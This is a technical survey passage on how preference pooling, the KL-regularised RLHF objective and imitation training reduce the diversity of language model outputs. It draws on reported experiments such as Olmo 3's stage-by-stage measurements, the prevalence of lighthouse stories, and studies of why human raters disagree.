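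Borda count ignores how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises students on applying to college and could mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of the raters are well off and find the information a slight nuisance, worth −1 to them, and it is worth 10 to the other 20%. Mentioning the grant has an average value of 1.2, but raters prefer the answer without it in 80% of comparisons, so the reward model gives the answer that mentions it a lower score.

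One of their experiments with artificial data shows how this can count against answers that divide people. Each answer is a number from 0 to 1. All raters value an answer below 0.8 at its own number. From 0.8 upward, half of the raters value an answer at twice its number and the other half value it at zero. The rewards that the standard method learned closely followed Borda count, which ranks the answer 0.9 level with an undisputed answer worth only 0.4, even though the average value of the first is 0.9. Half of the raters prefer 0.9 to 90% of the alternatives, but Borda count ignores how strongly they prefer it, and the other half prefer it to almost none.

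Pooling does no such harm when the differences between raters are of the same kind and size for every answer. The reward model then ranks answers by their average value, which is what a developer would want. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that in other cases, no method can reliably recover the average from comparisons alone.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, reached a similar conclusion for raters who waver, as in the condolence example. They describe the fitted rewards as those of a "mythical user" who best explains everyone's choices. Optimising for this user under the KL constraint can leave the average real user far worse off than necessary, and how much worse depends on which pairs of answers the raters compared. These are worst-case results over all possible populations, so they don't show how often such harm occurs.

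Borda count ranks answers, and the ranking may favour a compromise, a majority's favourite or simply the best answer. The ranking does not make a model narrow by itself, because lower-ranked answers disappear only when training concentrates on those at the top.

### Scores that record disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proposed a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores, a method they call distributional preference learning. In one version, the range is a bell curve with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the chance that $a$ beats $b$ is

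$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference into a probability. A second version assigns probabilities to a fixed list of scores. In both, an answer that some raters love and others hate should get a wide range. The share of all variation in scores that lies between answers and not within their ranges is called $r^2$, so a low $r^2$ suggests a lot of hidden context.

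They tested this on a public dataset from Anthropic in which raters judged some replies for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. With the bell-curve version, $r^2$ was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. The method detected that the combined data followed two standards, without labels showing which comparison followed which. But hidden context in this sense includes plain inconsistency, so a wide range can mean that raters disagree or that each of them is unsure.

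The researchers then scored each reply by the bottom of its range, to avoid replies that are helpful by one standard and harmful by the other. On prompts designed to get around safety training, the standard reward model scored the harmful reply higher 25% of the time. Scoring by the bottom of the range lowered this to 20% for the bell-curve version and 13% for the other, but reduced accuracy on ordinary helpfulness by about two percentage points. This method is sensible when one side of the disagreement is about harm, but for matters of taste it would narrow the output further. In the condolence example, the worst score is −0.5 for the middle letter and −2 for each of the other two, so the method would favour the compromise even more strongly. Recording disagreement protects variety only if developers use the record to do so.

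### How a slim majority becomes near unanimity

The second mechanism needs only two answers. Suppose 55% of choices favour X and 45% favour Y. The reward model fits this exactly with a reward gap of log(55/45), or 0.20. Putting that gap into the solution of the RLHF objective gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(X)}{\pi^*(Y)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(X)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(Y)} \left(\frac{55}{45}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

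If the starting split is even, β = 1 reproduces the raters' split of 55 to 45. With β = 0.1 the split is 88 to 12, and with β = 0.05 it is 98 to 2. The raters' preferences and the reward model are the same in all three cases.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) say in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* that developers usually choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the odds to a power between 10 and 100. At β = 0.1, a preference of 80 to 20 becomes 99.9999% to 0.0001%. At β = 0.01, a split of 51 to 49, which might be the choice between two synonyms, becomes 98 to 2. The effect of β also depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. If the minority's choices are mostly mistakes, the amplification is useful because it works like a majority vote. Slocum and colleagues concede this and suggest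 it as one reason their more varied models lost quality when they pushed variety too far.

### Preference collapse and preference matching

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case, in which training almost eliminates a minority's preference, preference collapse. They stress that this can happen even with a perfect reward model. A small β can cause it, and so can the starting model. If the starting model almost never gives Y, the trained model will rarely give Y either, even when β = 1 and most raters prefer Y.

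They define a preference-matching model as one that gives each answer in proportion to the exponential of its reward:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')}}$$

With two answers, this is the split of the raters' choices. To find a training objective with this solution, they replaced the KL penalty with an unknown function $R$ of the answer's probability and maximised the average of $r + R(\pi)$. At the maximum, every answer must satisfy

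$$r + R(\pi) + \pi R'(\pi) = \text{constant}$$

For a matching model, $r$ equals $\log \pi$ plus a constant. Substituting this and differentiating with respect to $\pi$ gives

$$\pi R''(\pi) + 2R'(\pi) + \frac{1}{\pi} = 0$$

The first two terms are the second derivative of $\pi R(\pi)$, so integrating twice gives $R(\pi) = -\log \pi$, plus terms that don't affect the solution. The new objective is therefore to maximise the average of

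$$r(x,y) - \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

The average of $-\log \pi$ is the entropy of the output, so this objective rewards variety directly, with a fixed weight of 1. Standard RLHF reduces to the same objective when β = 1 and the starting model gives every possible answer equally often.

That equivalence points to a practical problem, because nearly all possible strings of tokens are nonsense. When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta, on this objective, its perplexity rose to 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. A larger model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, answered one prompt by repeating the word "thank" over and over. Xiao and colleagues therefore limited the entropy term to text to which the starting model assigns a reasonably high probability, and kept a KL penalty for the rest.

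They tested this version by drawing two replies to each prompt and measuring how far the model's relative probabilities for the two were from those the reward model implied. By this measure, the models matched the reward model better, with the divergence falling from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama 2 and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT. But their output also became less varied, with its entropy falling from 1.05 to 0.79 for Llama 2 and from 1.85 to 1.71 for OPT. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the limited version concentrates on text above the probability threshold.

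The divergence is also an imperfect measure of whether a minority view survives. It compares two exact strings, and a longer string usually has a far lower probability than a shorter one, whatever opinion it expresses. The researchers think length may explain why the starting models nearly always gave one of the two replies almost all of the relative probability.

Even a perfect preference-matching model might be less varied than people. In the opening five-answer example, with the mean ratings as rewards, the model would give A 64% of the time, while people gave it 40%. People often give answers that they would not choose if they saw a better one, and the reward is based only on their choices.

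### A narrow target

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, a paper later presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, make a broader argument about reinforcement learning. Training moves a model toward the solution of its objective, which they call the target distribution. If the target is narrow, then better optimisation, more data and more computing power will all make the model narrower. They compare the probabilities of two answers in the target:

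$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

With a β of 0.001, which the researchers describe as commonly used, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-scoring of two initially equally likely answers more than 10⁴³ times as probable as the other. If two answers earn equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities does not change. In tasks such as mathematics, every correct answer usually earns a reward of 1, so a correct but unusual solution never becomes more probable relative to the usual one.

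When both the rewards and the starting probabilities differ, β determines which matters more. In one of their examples, a familiar answer has a reward of 0.75 and a starting log-probability of −4.05, and a rarer answer has a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. The two are equally probable in the target when β is 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. The familiar answer is more probable than the rarer one if β is higher than that, and less probable if β is lower.

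The title is a little stronger than the argument. GX-Chen and colleagues count a target as varied only if all high-reward answers have a high probability. When rewards are equal, a target can fail this test because the starting model was already narrow, even though training hasn't changed the proportions of the good answers. Only differences in reward make the target narrower than the starting model's mix of good answers.

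GX-Chen and colleagues also dispute the popular explanation that the narrowing comes from reverse KL, the form of KL penalty used in RLHF, which averages over the answers of the model in training. Researchers often call reverse KL mode-seeking, meaning that it concentrates a model on one cluster of good answers at the expense of others. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this happens when a model is too limited to fit its target. A flexible model can match a target with several clusters under either reverse KL or forward KL, which averages over the starting model's answers. Switching the penalty to forward KL also changes the target, and the new one may be just as narrow.

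Two other papers still attribute the narrowing to reverse KL. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) argues that reverse KL makes models concentrate on a few probable regions of the target, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces mode collapse to it when the model can't match the target exactly. The two sides are mostly describing different situations, since the argument about targets concerns a perfectly trained model and real models are not perfectly trained. The two papers also propose choosing a target first and then using forward KL to move the model toward it, rather than changing the penalty.

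The solution that GX-Chen and colleagues propose is to change the rewards. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), takes all answers with a reward above a threshold, picks the one that is most common under the starting model, $z$, and gives every other good answer $y$ the reward

$$\bar{r}(y) = r(z) + \beta\,\big(\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$$

Good answers that were rarer at the start get a larger bonus. In the target, the bonus exactly cancels the differences in starting probability, so all the good answers become equally common.

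In a test on creative questions, they trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, with several methods. The average number of distinct kinds of reply was 4.01 before training, 3.96 and 3.88 after two standard methods, and 4.14 and 4.62 after two versions of MARA. The standard errors are about 0.25, so only 4.62 stands out. Diversity measured with embeddings fell from 0.220 to about 0.19 under every method, including MARA. Standard training narrowed the replies only slightly, far less than a target with ratios like 10⁴³ would suggest. Real training stops well before it reaches its target, so the formula predicts the direction of change much better than its size.

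### Where the two arguments differ

Xiao et al. and GX-Chen et al. start from the same formula. They agree that training can still produce a narrow model when the reward model and optimisation are perfect, and that replacing the KL penalty with another divergence will not reliably prevent this. They disagree about what the model should do instead. The table shows how often the ideal model trained with each method would give X in the 55-to-45 example, with both answers above MARA's threshold.

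| X in the starting model | Standard, β = 1 | Standard, β = 0.1 | Preference matching | MARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 65% | 55% | 50% |
| 50% | 55% | 88% | 55% | 50% |
| 80% | 83% | 97% | 55% | 50% |

Preference matching reproduces how often people chose each answer, which suits questions on which a developer wants to represent a population. MARA treats every answer above the threshold as equally good, however many people preferred it, so it suits problems with several correct solutions. Someone has to set that threshold, and if it fell between X and Y, MARA would not protect the minority's answer.

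The two papers differ on entropy only in the weight it is given. Xiao and colleagues use entropy as their remedy, while GX-Chen and colleagues say it has the same exponential problem as the KL penalty. A reward gap of 0.1 makes the better answer about 1.1 times as common as the worse one at a weight of 1, and about 10⁴³ times as common at a weight of 0.001.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the narrowing to the aim of maximising average reward. Slocum and colleagues name the KL penalty as the cause, but the penalty opposes the narrowing, because without it the best policy would be to give the highest-scoring answer every time. Its only faults are that it is usually too weak to preserve variety and that it pulls the model back toward the starting distribution rather than toward people's preferences.

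### Whether the mechanisms need a lean to start from

One objection is that these mechanisms amplify an existing imbalance but don't create one. If raters were evenly split between X and Y and the starting model gave both equally often, the formula would leave them at 50 to 50 for any β. Something else, such as typicality bias or a real difference in quality, would have to create the imbalance first.

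The reply is correct about the formula, but a small lean towards one answer can easily arise. If 100 people with no preference each choose between two answers at random, the result will be at least as lopsided as 55 to 45 more than a third of the time. A reward model fitted to that result would have a gap of 0.20 or more, and with β = 0.1 the target would give one answer at least 88% of the time. Real reward models learn from many questions at once, so their errors will not match this example exactly. The lean can also come from the starting model, which rarely gives two good answers equally often.

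Pooling ratings can also produce a preference for an answer that no group likes best, as with the middle letter. But this only happens when there are differences in how much people gain and lose, so pooling turns one kind of imbalance in the ratings into another.

An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues suggests that a model's answers can narrow even without a difference in reward. They asked Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random and gave it the same reward for either number if the format was right. They repeated the training across a range of β values, and in all but one of the standard runs the model ended up giving only one number. In most runs this was 1, which the starting model already favoured. With MARA, the model still gave the two numbers about equally often in many runs.

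With equal rewards, the target should keep the starting ratio of 1s to 2s, so a run that ended on 2 had moved away from its target. Some of the narrowing must therefore come from the training process. One plausible reason is that training reinforces the answers the model happens to produce, so a number that comes up more often early on gets reinforced more often and becomes even more common. This is a toy task on a small model, but it weakens the claim that narrowing always begins with the raters.

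Random errors in the reward would favour a rare answer about as often as a common one, so they cannot consistently push models in one direction. If training repeatedly moves models toward conventional answers by more than the starting proportions explain, then either those answers are better or something in the ratings favours them.

### What would separate these mechanisms from typicality bias

Changing β would not show which explanation is correct, because both predict a narrower model as β shrinks. Under typicality bias, the model narrows because the exponent γ grows.

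Questions on which the compromise is rare would be more informative. In the condolence example, the middle letter made up 10% of the starting model's output and the letters at 0 and 10 made up 45% each. Pooling favours the middle letter, while typicality bias favours the other two because they are more common. Researchers could test these opposing predictions with a set of such questions and raters whose ideals they had measured beforehand.

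The other requirement is knowing who made each choice. If typicality bias causes the narrowing, most individual raters should tend to choose the more conventional of two equally good answers. If pooling causes it, individuals may lean in opposite directions, and the preference for one answer appears only in the total. Datasets with one anonymous choice per rater can't distinguish these cases. Gölz and colleagues proved that different populations, with different best answers, can produce the same data when each person makes a single comparison. Researchers would need many choices from each identified rater, including repeats of the same pair, to tell a firm preference from wavering.

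They could then train a separate reward model on each rater's choices and one on all the raters' choices combined, and optimise a model against each with the same β. If the single-rater models were as narrow as the pooled model and favoured the same conventional answers, pooling would not be needed to explain the narrowing. If each was narrow but favoured different answers, optimisation would explain the loss of variety within each model, and combining the raters would explain why only one set of answers remains.

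## How much narrowing is the removal of bad answers, and where in training it happens

If typical answers score higher because they are better, training should mostly remove bad answers. If answers become less diverse because raters prefer familiar ones, or because of how developers combine and optimise ratings, training should remove good answers too, and most of the loss should come at the stage that uses preference data. Researchers can check this by measuring one model's answers after each stage of training.

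### Early reports of mode collapse

Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) compared davinci, an OpenAI base model, with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. When asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 almost always replied that there was no one answer, and it often gave the next word a probability above 99%. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 100, it strongly favoured 97, while davinci's answers were spread fairly evenly, with a slight lean toward 42. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes improbable words more likely, produced gibberish before it produced a different answer.

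The post attributed the narrowing to RLHF, but according to a correction now at the top, OpenAI had not used RLHF on this model. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a follow-up, reports that OpenAI had trained it to imitate highly rated samples. The follow-up also found less collapse in models trained with RLHF, whose output was in some cases more varied than a base model's. The original post was still right that the model's output had narrowed, and human ratings played a part because they determined which samples the model imitated.

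Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues ran a more controlled test in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate summaries of Reddit posts, then applied RLHF using about 64,000 human comparisons. For each of 500 posts, they drew 16 summaries from the model before RLHF and 16 after. After RLHF, the summaries of a post were much more alike in wording and meaning, though they contradicted one another about as often as before. Both sets of summaries came after imitation training, so the comparison does not measure any variety lost at that stage. For general instructions, they found no meaningful difference in variety, possibly because their measures suit short texts.

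One result from Kirk and colleagues doesn't fit the formula for the ideal model under RLHF. A larger β should hold the model closer to its more varied starting point, but when they raised β, the summaries became even less varied. As in the experiment with the numbers 1 and 2, real training had an effect that the formula leaves out. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* measured the training stages separately and distinguished variety in a model's next-token predictions from variety in its finished answers. Imitation and reward-based training affected these two kinds of variety differently.

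### One base model, three kinds of training

The most detailed measurements come from *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* by Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026). They used Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the training data and a copy of the model after each training stage. They tested 13 of these copies, all with 7 billion parameters.

The copies belong to three lineages with the same base model. The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. They learned this by imitating about 2.3 million examples from two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct models answer directly, and their 2.2 million examples came from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. Both lineages then went through preference training (DPO) and finally reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. The six RL-Zero models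 went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

Karouzos and colleagues gave the models prompts from 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, programming, stories and questions about contested values. They drew 16 answers to each prompt, removed any written-out reasoning and measured the average distance between the answers' embeddings. The table gives this distance as a percentage of the base model's, averaged over the tasks.

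| After this stage | Think | Instruct | RL-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 38% | 62% | – |
| Preference training | 34% | 39% | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 38% | 34% | 93% |

Nearly all of the Think models' loss of variety happened during imitation, before they had seen any preference data. The Instruct column is a little misleading because the Instruct models started from the Think model after imitation, at 38%, and not from the base model. Training on the broader examples raised variety to 62%, and preference training then cut it to 39%. That was the largest drop in the Instruct models' own training, but the earlier drop during the Think model's imitation training was much larger.

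By the end of training, the 16 answers to a prompt had an average Vendi score of about 1.8 in both lineages, compared with 3.4 for the base model. This score uses the same embeddings, so it is not independent evidence. The wording did not become more uniform in the same way. On story prompts, a measure of distinct words and phrases rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the final Think model, which alone would suggest more varied stories, but the distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

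The researchers also tested whether writing out the reasoning made the Think models' answers so similar. They report that making the models skip the reasoning did not bring back variety, and conclude that the narrowing lies in what the models had learned. Their figures support this for most tasks but not for summaries. On the three summary tasks, the distance between answers roughly doubled when the final model skipped its reasoning. The summaries also became much worse. On one of these tasks, an AI judge preferred them to the reference summaries 50% of the time, down from 98%. Much of the recovered variety may therefore have come from poor summaries.

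The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's variety, but they improved less than Think and Instruct. They solved 50 to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems at the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think, 80% for Instruct and 56% for the base model. Their stories were about as good as the base model's, since nothing in their training rewarded good stories. But reinforcement learning can narrow a model considerably. On the same mathematics problems, it removed an amount of variety from the Instruct model equal to 37% of the base model's.

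### Errors and good answers

For tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues could separate the loss of wrong answers from the loss of right ones. They measured the distance between answers twice, once for all 16 and once for the correct ones only. If training had only removed errors, the second distance would not have changed. The share of the lost variety that persists among correct answers is

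$$\frac{D_c^{\text{base}} - D_c^{\text{trained}}}{D_a^{\text{base}} - D_a^{\text{trained}}}$$

where $D_a$ is the distance for all answers and $D_c$ the distance for correct ones.

The share was about 83% for following precise instructions, such as a required format, and 57 to 64% for mathematics. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, it was under 10%. The figure depends on the model. For the finished Think model on the school mathematics problems, $D_a$ fell from 0.172 to 0.051 and $D_c$ from 0.135 to 0.050, which gives a share of 70%. Lake and colleagues' view that narrowing is mostly harmless therefore fits some tasks much better than others.

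The low figure for programming is weaker evidence than it looks. The base model rarely solved these problems, so there were few correct programs to compare. The comparison also covers only prompts with at least two correct answers, so a stronger model's average includes harder problems. Correct answers can also differ in quality. Every correct solution to a mathematics problem reaches the same number, so the lost variety was in the explanations, some of which were probably confusing. Zhang and colleagues' estimate of typicality bias had the same weakness.

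Stories have no correct answer, so the researchers asked an AI judge, GPT-4.1-mini, to compare each model's stories with the base model's. It preferred the final Think and Instruct models in over 97% of comparisons, although their stories were about 63% less varied. Most of both changes came early. After imitation alone, the Think model already won 96.8% of comparisons and had lost 56% of its variety. Preference training and reinforcement learning removed a little more variety and raised the win rate by only half a percentage point. But the win rate had almost no room left to rise, so the later stages may have improved the stories in ways this test could not detect. The base model was also a weak opponent, since base models often fail to write a complete story. Beating it is weak evidence of how the stories would compare with human ones, and AI judges may have preferences that people don't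 share.

On one task, TruthfulQA, training clearly removed good answers without improving the typical answer. Its 817 questions each invite a common misconception, like the question about the capital of Pennsylvania. The table shows how often the models got these questions right.

| Model | One answer | Most common of 16 answers | At least one of 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.0% | 8.6% | 28.5% |
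| Think, final | 8.6% | 6.9% | 19.3% |
| Instruct, final | 8.1% | 8.0% | 19.6% |

Taking a model's most common answer usually improves accuracy. On the school mathematics problems, it raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%. On TruthfulQA, it lowered accuracy slightly, because the most common answer was often the misconception. This was also true of the base model, so training did not create the problem. But the trained models were much less likely than the base model to give a correct answer even once in 16 attempts.

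### Narrowing without new human ratings

These models narrowed with little input from human raters. Their preference pairs came largely from delta learning, in which developers pair an answer from a stronger model with one from a weaker model and label the stronger model's answer as preferred. For the Instruct models, the developers added pairs judged by a GPT model. For most pairs, then, no person had chosen the more familiar answer, and there were no differing human tastes to combine.

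So neither typicality bias in new ratings nor the pooling of raters who disagree can be the main cause of narrowing in these models. Optimisation could still be a cause, because it strengthens a preference for one kind of answer wherever that preference comes from, and preference training did remove a good deal of variety from the Instruct models. But optimisation can't explain the largest loss, which happened while the Think models were being trained to imitate examples. Nik Khah and Bahreini's small models also became more predictable mostly at the imitation stage.

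Human preferences may still have had an indirect effect, because the GPT models that supplied examples and judgements had been trained on them. If raters of those models rewarded familiar answers, a new model could learn to favour such answers by imitation, without any new human ratings. *Generative AI mode collapse* argues that this happened to many models that imitate ChatGPT, but gives no measurements. The Olmo results are compatible with this argument and with the simpler possibility that any two teacher models would provide too narrow a set of examples.

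### Tracing the lighthouse keeper

To find where some particular answers come from, Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, asked four models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, to write a story, with no further instructions. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, among them "Elias", "Mara", "clockmaker" and "lighthouse". Half mentioned a lighthouse, and about a quarter mentioned the name Elias.

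These words are uncommon in human fiction and in the text used to train the Olmo 3 base model. "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent in the models' stories as in a collection of 2,700 recent English novels. Fewer than 4% of the 78,958 stories in Olmo 3's post-training data contained any of the 11 words. The proportion rose with each stage, from 3.0% of the stories used for imitation to 8.0% in preference training and 10.9% in reinforcement learning.

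That rise doesn't show whether preference training taught the model to favour lighthouse stories, because Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred story in each preference pair. If the rejected stories contained the words just as often, the pairs would have given the model no reason to favour those words. The researchers suspect a different cause. Much of the post-training fiction involves copyrighted characters or adult content, and training that steers a model away from both may leave it with few harmless stories to draw on. They have not tested this idea, but if it is right, some of the narrowing comes from developers' content rules and has little to do with what readers enjoy.

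The lighthouse stories also seem to conflict with the formula behind typicality bias, which predicts that training will magnify whatever the base model already found most probable. "Elias" was rare in the base model's training text, just as 97 was not the number davinci was most likely to give. However, a name that is rare across billions of documents could still be probable at the start of a story, and Hamilton and Mimno did not measure which stories the base model would have written. A rare name can also appear in a familiar kind of story, such as one about a kindly old lighthouse keeper. Raters in the analogy experiment liked unusual words but obvious interpretations, and readers may like a similar combination in stories.

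### When models are more varied than people

Imitation doesn't have to narrow a model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* measures the chance that two answers to the same question match, and divides the model's chance by the people's. In the five-answer example, the chances are 0.745 and 0.265, so the ratio is 2.8. A ratio below 1 means the model's answers are more varied than the people's.

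The researchers gave four small models questions from three large opinion surveys and described the group whose answers they should imitate. Three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth was close to 1. On programming problems, two models from Google's Gemma family wrote less varied programs than people did, but two from Alibaba's Qwen family wrote more varied ones. Some of that extra variety may have come from programs that did not work, because the models' programs only had to be valid Python, while the human programs had all passed the problem's tests.

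The researchers then trained the models on people's answers. With more than about 3,000 survey answers, every model's median ratio was within 10% of 1 on all three surveys. Smaller training sets could move the ratio further from 1. The Qwen model that began close to 1 rose to 2.2 on one American survey before it came back down. On the programming problems, all four models moved closer to the human level, two by becoming more varied and two by becoming less varied.

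A short argument explains why enough human examples should have this effect. Let $p$ be the distribution of people's answers, $q$ the model's, and $C$ the chance that two answers match. The chance of a match is an average over pairs of answers, so it can't differ between the two sources by more than the total variation distance between their distributions of pairs. (This distance is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event.) A standard result called Pinsker's inequality limits the distance to the square root of half the KL divergence, and the divergence for pairs is twice that for single answers. The two factors cancel, which leaves

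$$|C(q) - C(p)| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}$$

With a divergence of 0.01, for example, the chances of a match can differ by at most 0.1. Imitation training lowers this divergence, which rises steeply when a model drops answers that people give, unlike the KL penalty in RLHF. A model that imitates people closely enough must therefore become about as varied as they are, although a model can be as varied as people and still give different answers.

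Imitation moves a model's variety up or down toward that of its examples, which helps to explain the Olmo results. Examples from two teachers left the Think models with 38% of the base model's variety, and a broader mixture raised the Instruct models to 62%. However, Karouzos and colleagues did not isolate the effect of the number of teachers, because the two sets of examples also differed in content and format.

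### An experiment that would settle the role of typicality

These measurements don't show how much narrowing human raters would cause if they were the only source of preferences. To find out, researchers would have to vary how often the preferred answer is the more typical one and keep everything else fixed. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) used a similar design for cultural values in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*. They trained copies of the same models toward opposite sides of everyday dilemmas, such as whether to put personal freedom or the group first. Whether trained by imitation, DPO or RLHF, the models increasingly chose the favoured side, even on topics the training had not covered. But the researchers decided which answers to label as preferred, so their results show how models respond to a one-sided signal, not whether people's choices contain one.

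The equivalent experiment on typicality would start with a base model and teach it to answer questions using varied examples written by people, to avoid the influence of teacher models. Researchers would draw pairs of answers from this model, ask experts to select pairs of equal quality, and have ordinary raters choose one answer from each. Suppose the raters chose the more typical answer in 5,900 of 10,000 pairs, about the strength of preference Zhang and colleagues estimated for a clear difference in typicality.

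The researchers would then build two training sets of 8,200 choices each from the same prompts. The balanced set would contain all 4,100 choices of the less typical answer and a random 4,100 choices of the more typical one. The unbalanced set would keep the raters' own proportions, with 4,838 choices of the more typical answer and 3,362 of the less typical one. The differences in typicality and length between paired answers should be similar in both sets. The researchers would train copies of the model on each set with the same β and number of steps, and repeat the training several times because a single run can drift toward one answer by chance.

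If the copies trained on the unbalanced set lost more good answers, raters' preference for typical text would explain the difference. If both sets led to the same loss, the training method would more likely be the cause. A third set, with pairs of unequal quality but the same balance of typicality, would show how much variety disappears because raters reject bad answers.

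## Whether disagreement among raters is information or noise

When 55 raters choose one answer and 45 choose another, training on their choices can make a model give the first answer almost every time. How much this matters depends on why the 45 chose as they did. If they have different tastes or values, the model serves nearly half the raters badly. If they were guessing, little information is lost.

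The case for keeping disagreement is strongest when a request has no correct answer. Two people can read the same condolence letter carefully and still disagree about whether it is too formal. Asking more people would measure the split more precisely but wouldn't remove it. A reward model may score two letters equally because raters are indifferent between them or because two groups of raters have strong, opposite preferences.

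Raters also disagree because they get tired, misread questions, or guess when two answers look equally good. They may understand "helpful" differently, or form an opinion only because someone asked for one. A model that reproduced every split among raters would reproduce this noise along with their real opinions. All three kinds of pluralism that Sorensen and colleagues describe assume that people have views stable enough to represent.

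### Causes that researchers can see in the answers

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied why raters disagreed in two datasets of human judgements. MultiPref contains about 10,000 pairs of answers with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 contains about 12,000 pairs with three to five raters each. They called a pair diverging if raters disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one rater who strongly preferred it. The original public release of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with high disagreement.

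The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each set and listed ten causes of disagreement. Three of the researchers then labeled 50 new pairs from each set, and a pair could have several causes. The table shows the main causes.

| Cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
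| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

In one unclear request, a user asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a database program. In one answer, the model described the server in the first person, and in the other it displayed a command prompt and waited. Both are reasonable readings of the request. Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement among raters comes from individual taste, not error.

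The labels are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because nobody asked the raters for their reasons. Nearly any two answers differ in length, so someone looking for a cause will often find one even if the raters were guessing. The researchers also labeled only pairs on which raters disagreed. Labeling pairs on which they agreed would show whether differences in length are more common when raters disagree.

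The number of splits also doesn't show whether disagreement is information or noise. Suppose four raters have the same preference, and each independently picks the better answer 80% of the time. They would all choose the same answer on about 41% of pairs (0.8⁴ + 0.2⁴) and would split on the other 59%, even though their tastes are the same.

The study gives better evidence that a single score hides disagreement. The researchers trained a small reward model on HelpSteer2's combined scores, which run from 1 to 5, and measured the gap it predicted between two answers. The average gap was 1.57 when raters agreed on the better answer and 0.86 when most called it a tie. It was 1.22 for diverging pairs, and 1.34 for diverging pairs with strong preferences on both sides. The 1.22 average is about halfway between those for agreement and a tie, although the researchers describe the gaps for diverging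 pairs as similar to those for agreement. Even so, the model predicted a larger gap when raters were more strongly divided, and the gap should be smaller in those cases if it is meant to reflect how far people agree.

### Twenty-five models and two metaphors

More raters per answer make it easier to see how opinions divide. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 judgements of each item after measuring how varied models' answers were. Their dataset, Infinity-Chat, contains 26,070 open-ended requests that people had sent to chatbots. They gave 100 of these to more than 70 models and analysed 25 of the models in detail, each of which answered each of the 100 requests 50 times.

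For each model and request, the researchers computed the average similarity between the embeddings of the 50 answers. This average was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Together, the 25 models gave 1,250 answers when asked for a metaphor about time, and most fell into two clusters. The larger cluster compared time to a river and the smaller compared it to a weaver.

Models from different companies also gave similar answers. The average similarity between two models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, with DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o at 0.81. Both of these models used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a line of phone cases. The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight models on average, so asking several models is a poor substitute for asking several people.

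Settings that favour less probable words helped somewhat, but 61% of the similarities were still above 0.8. The models' answers were only slightly less similar when requests were more open. Average similarity was 0.80 for requests that at least one person thought had more than 20 reasonable answers, and 0.84 for the rest.

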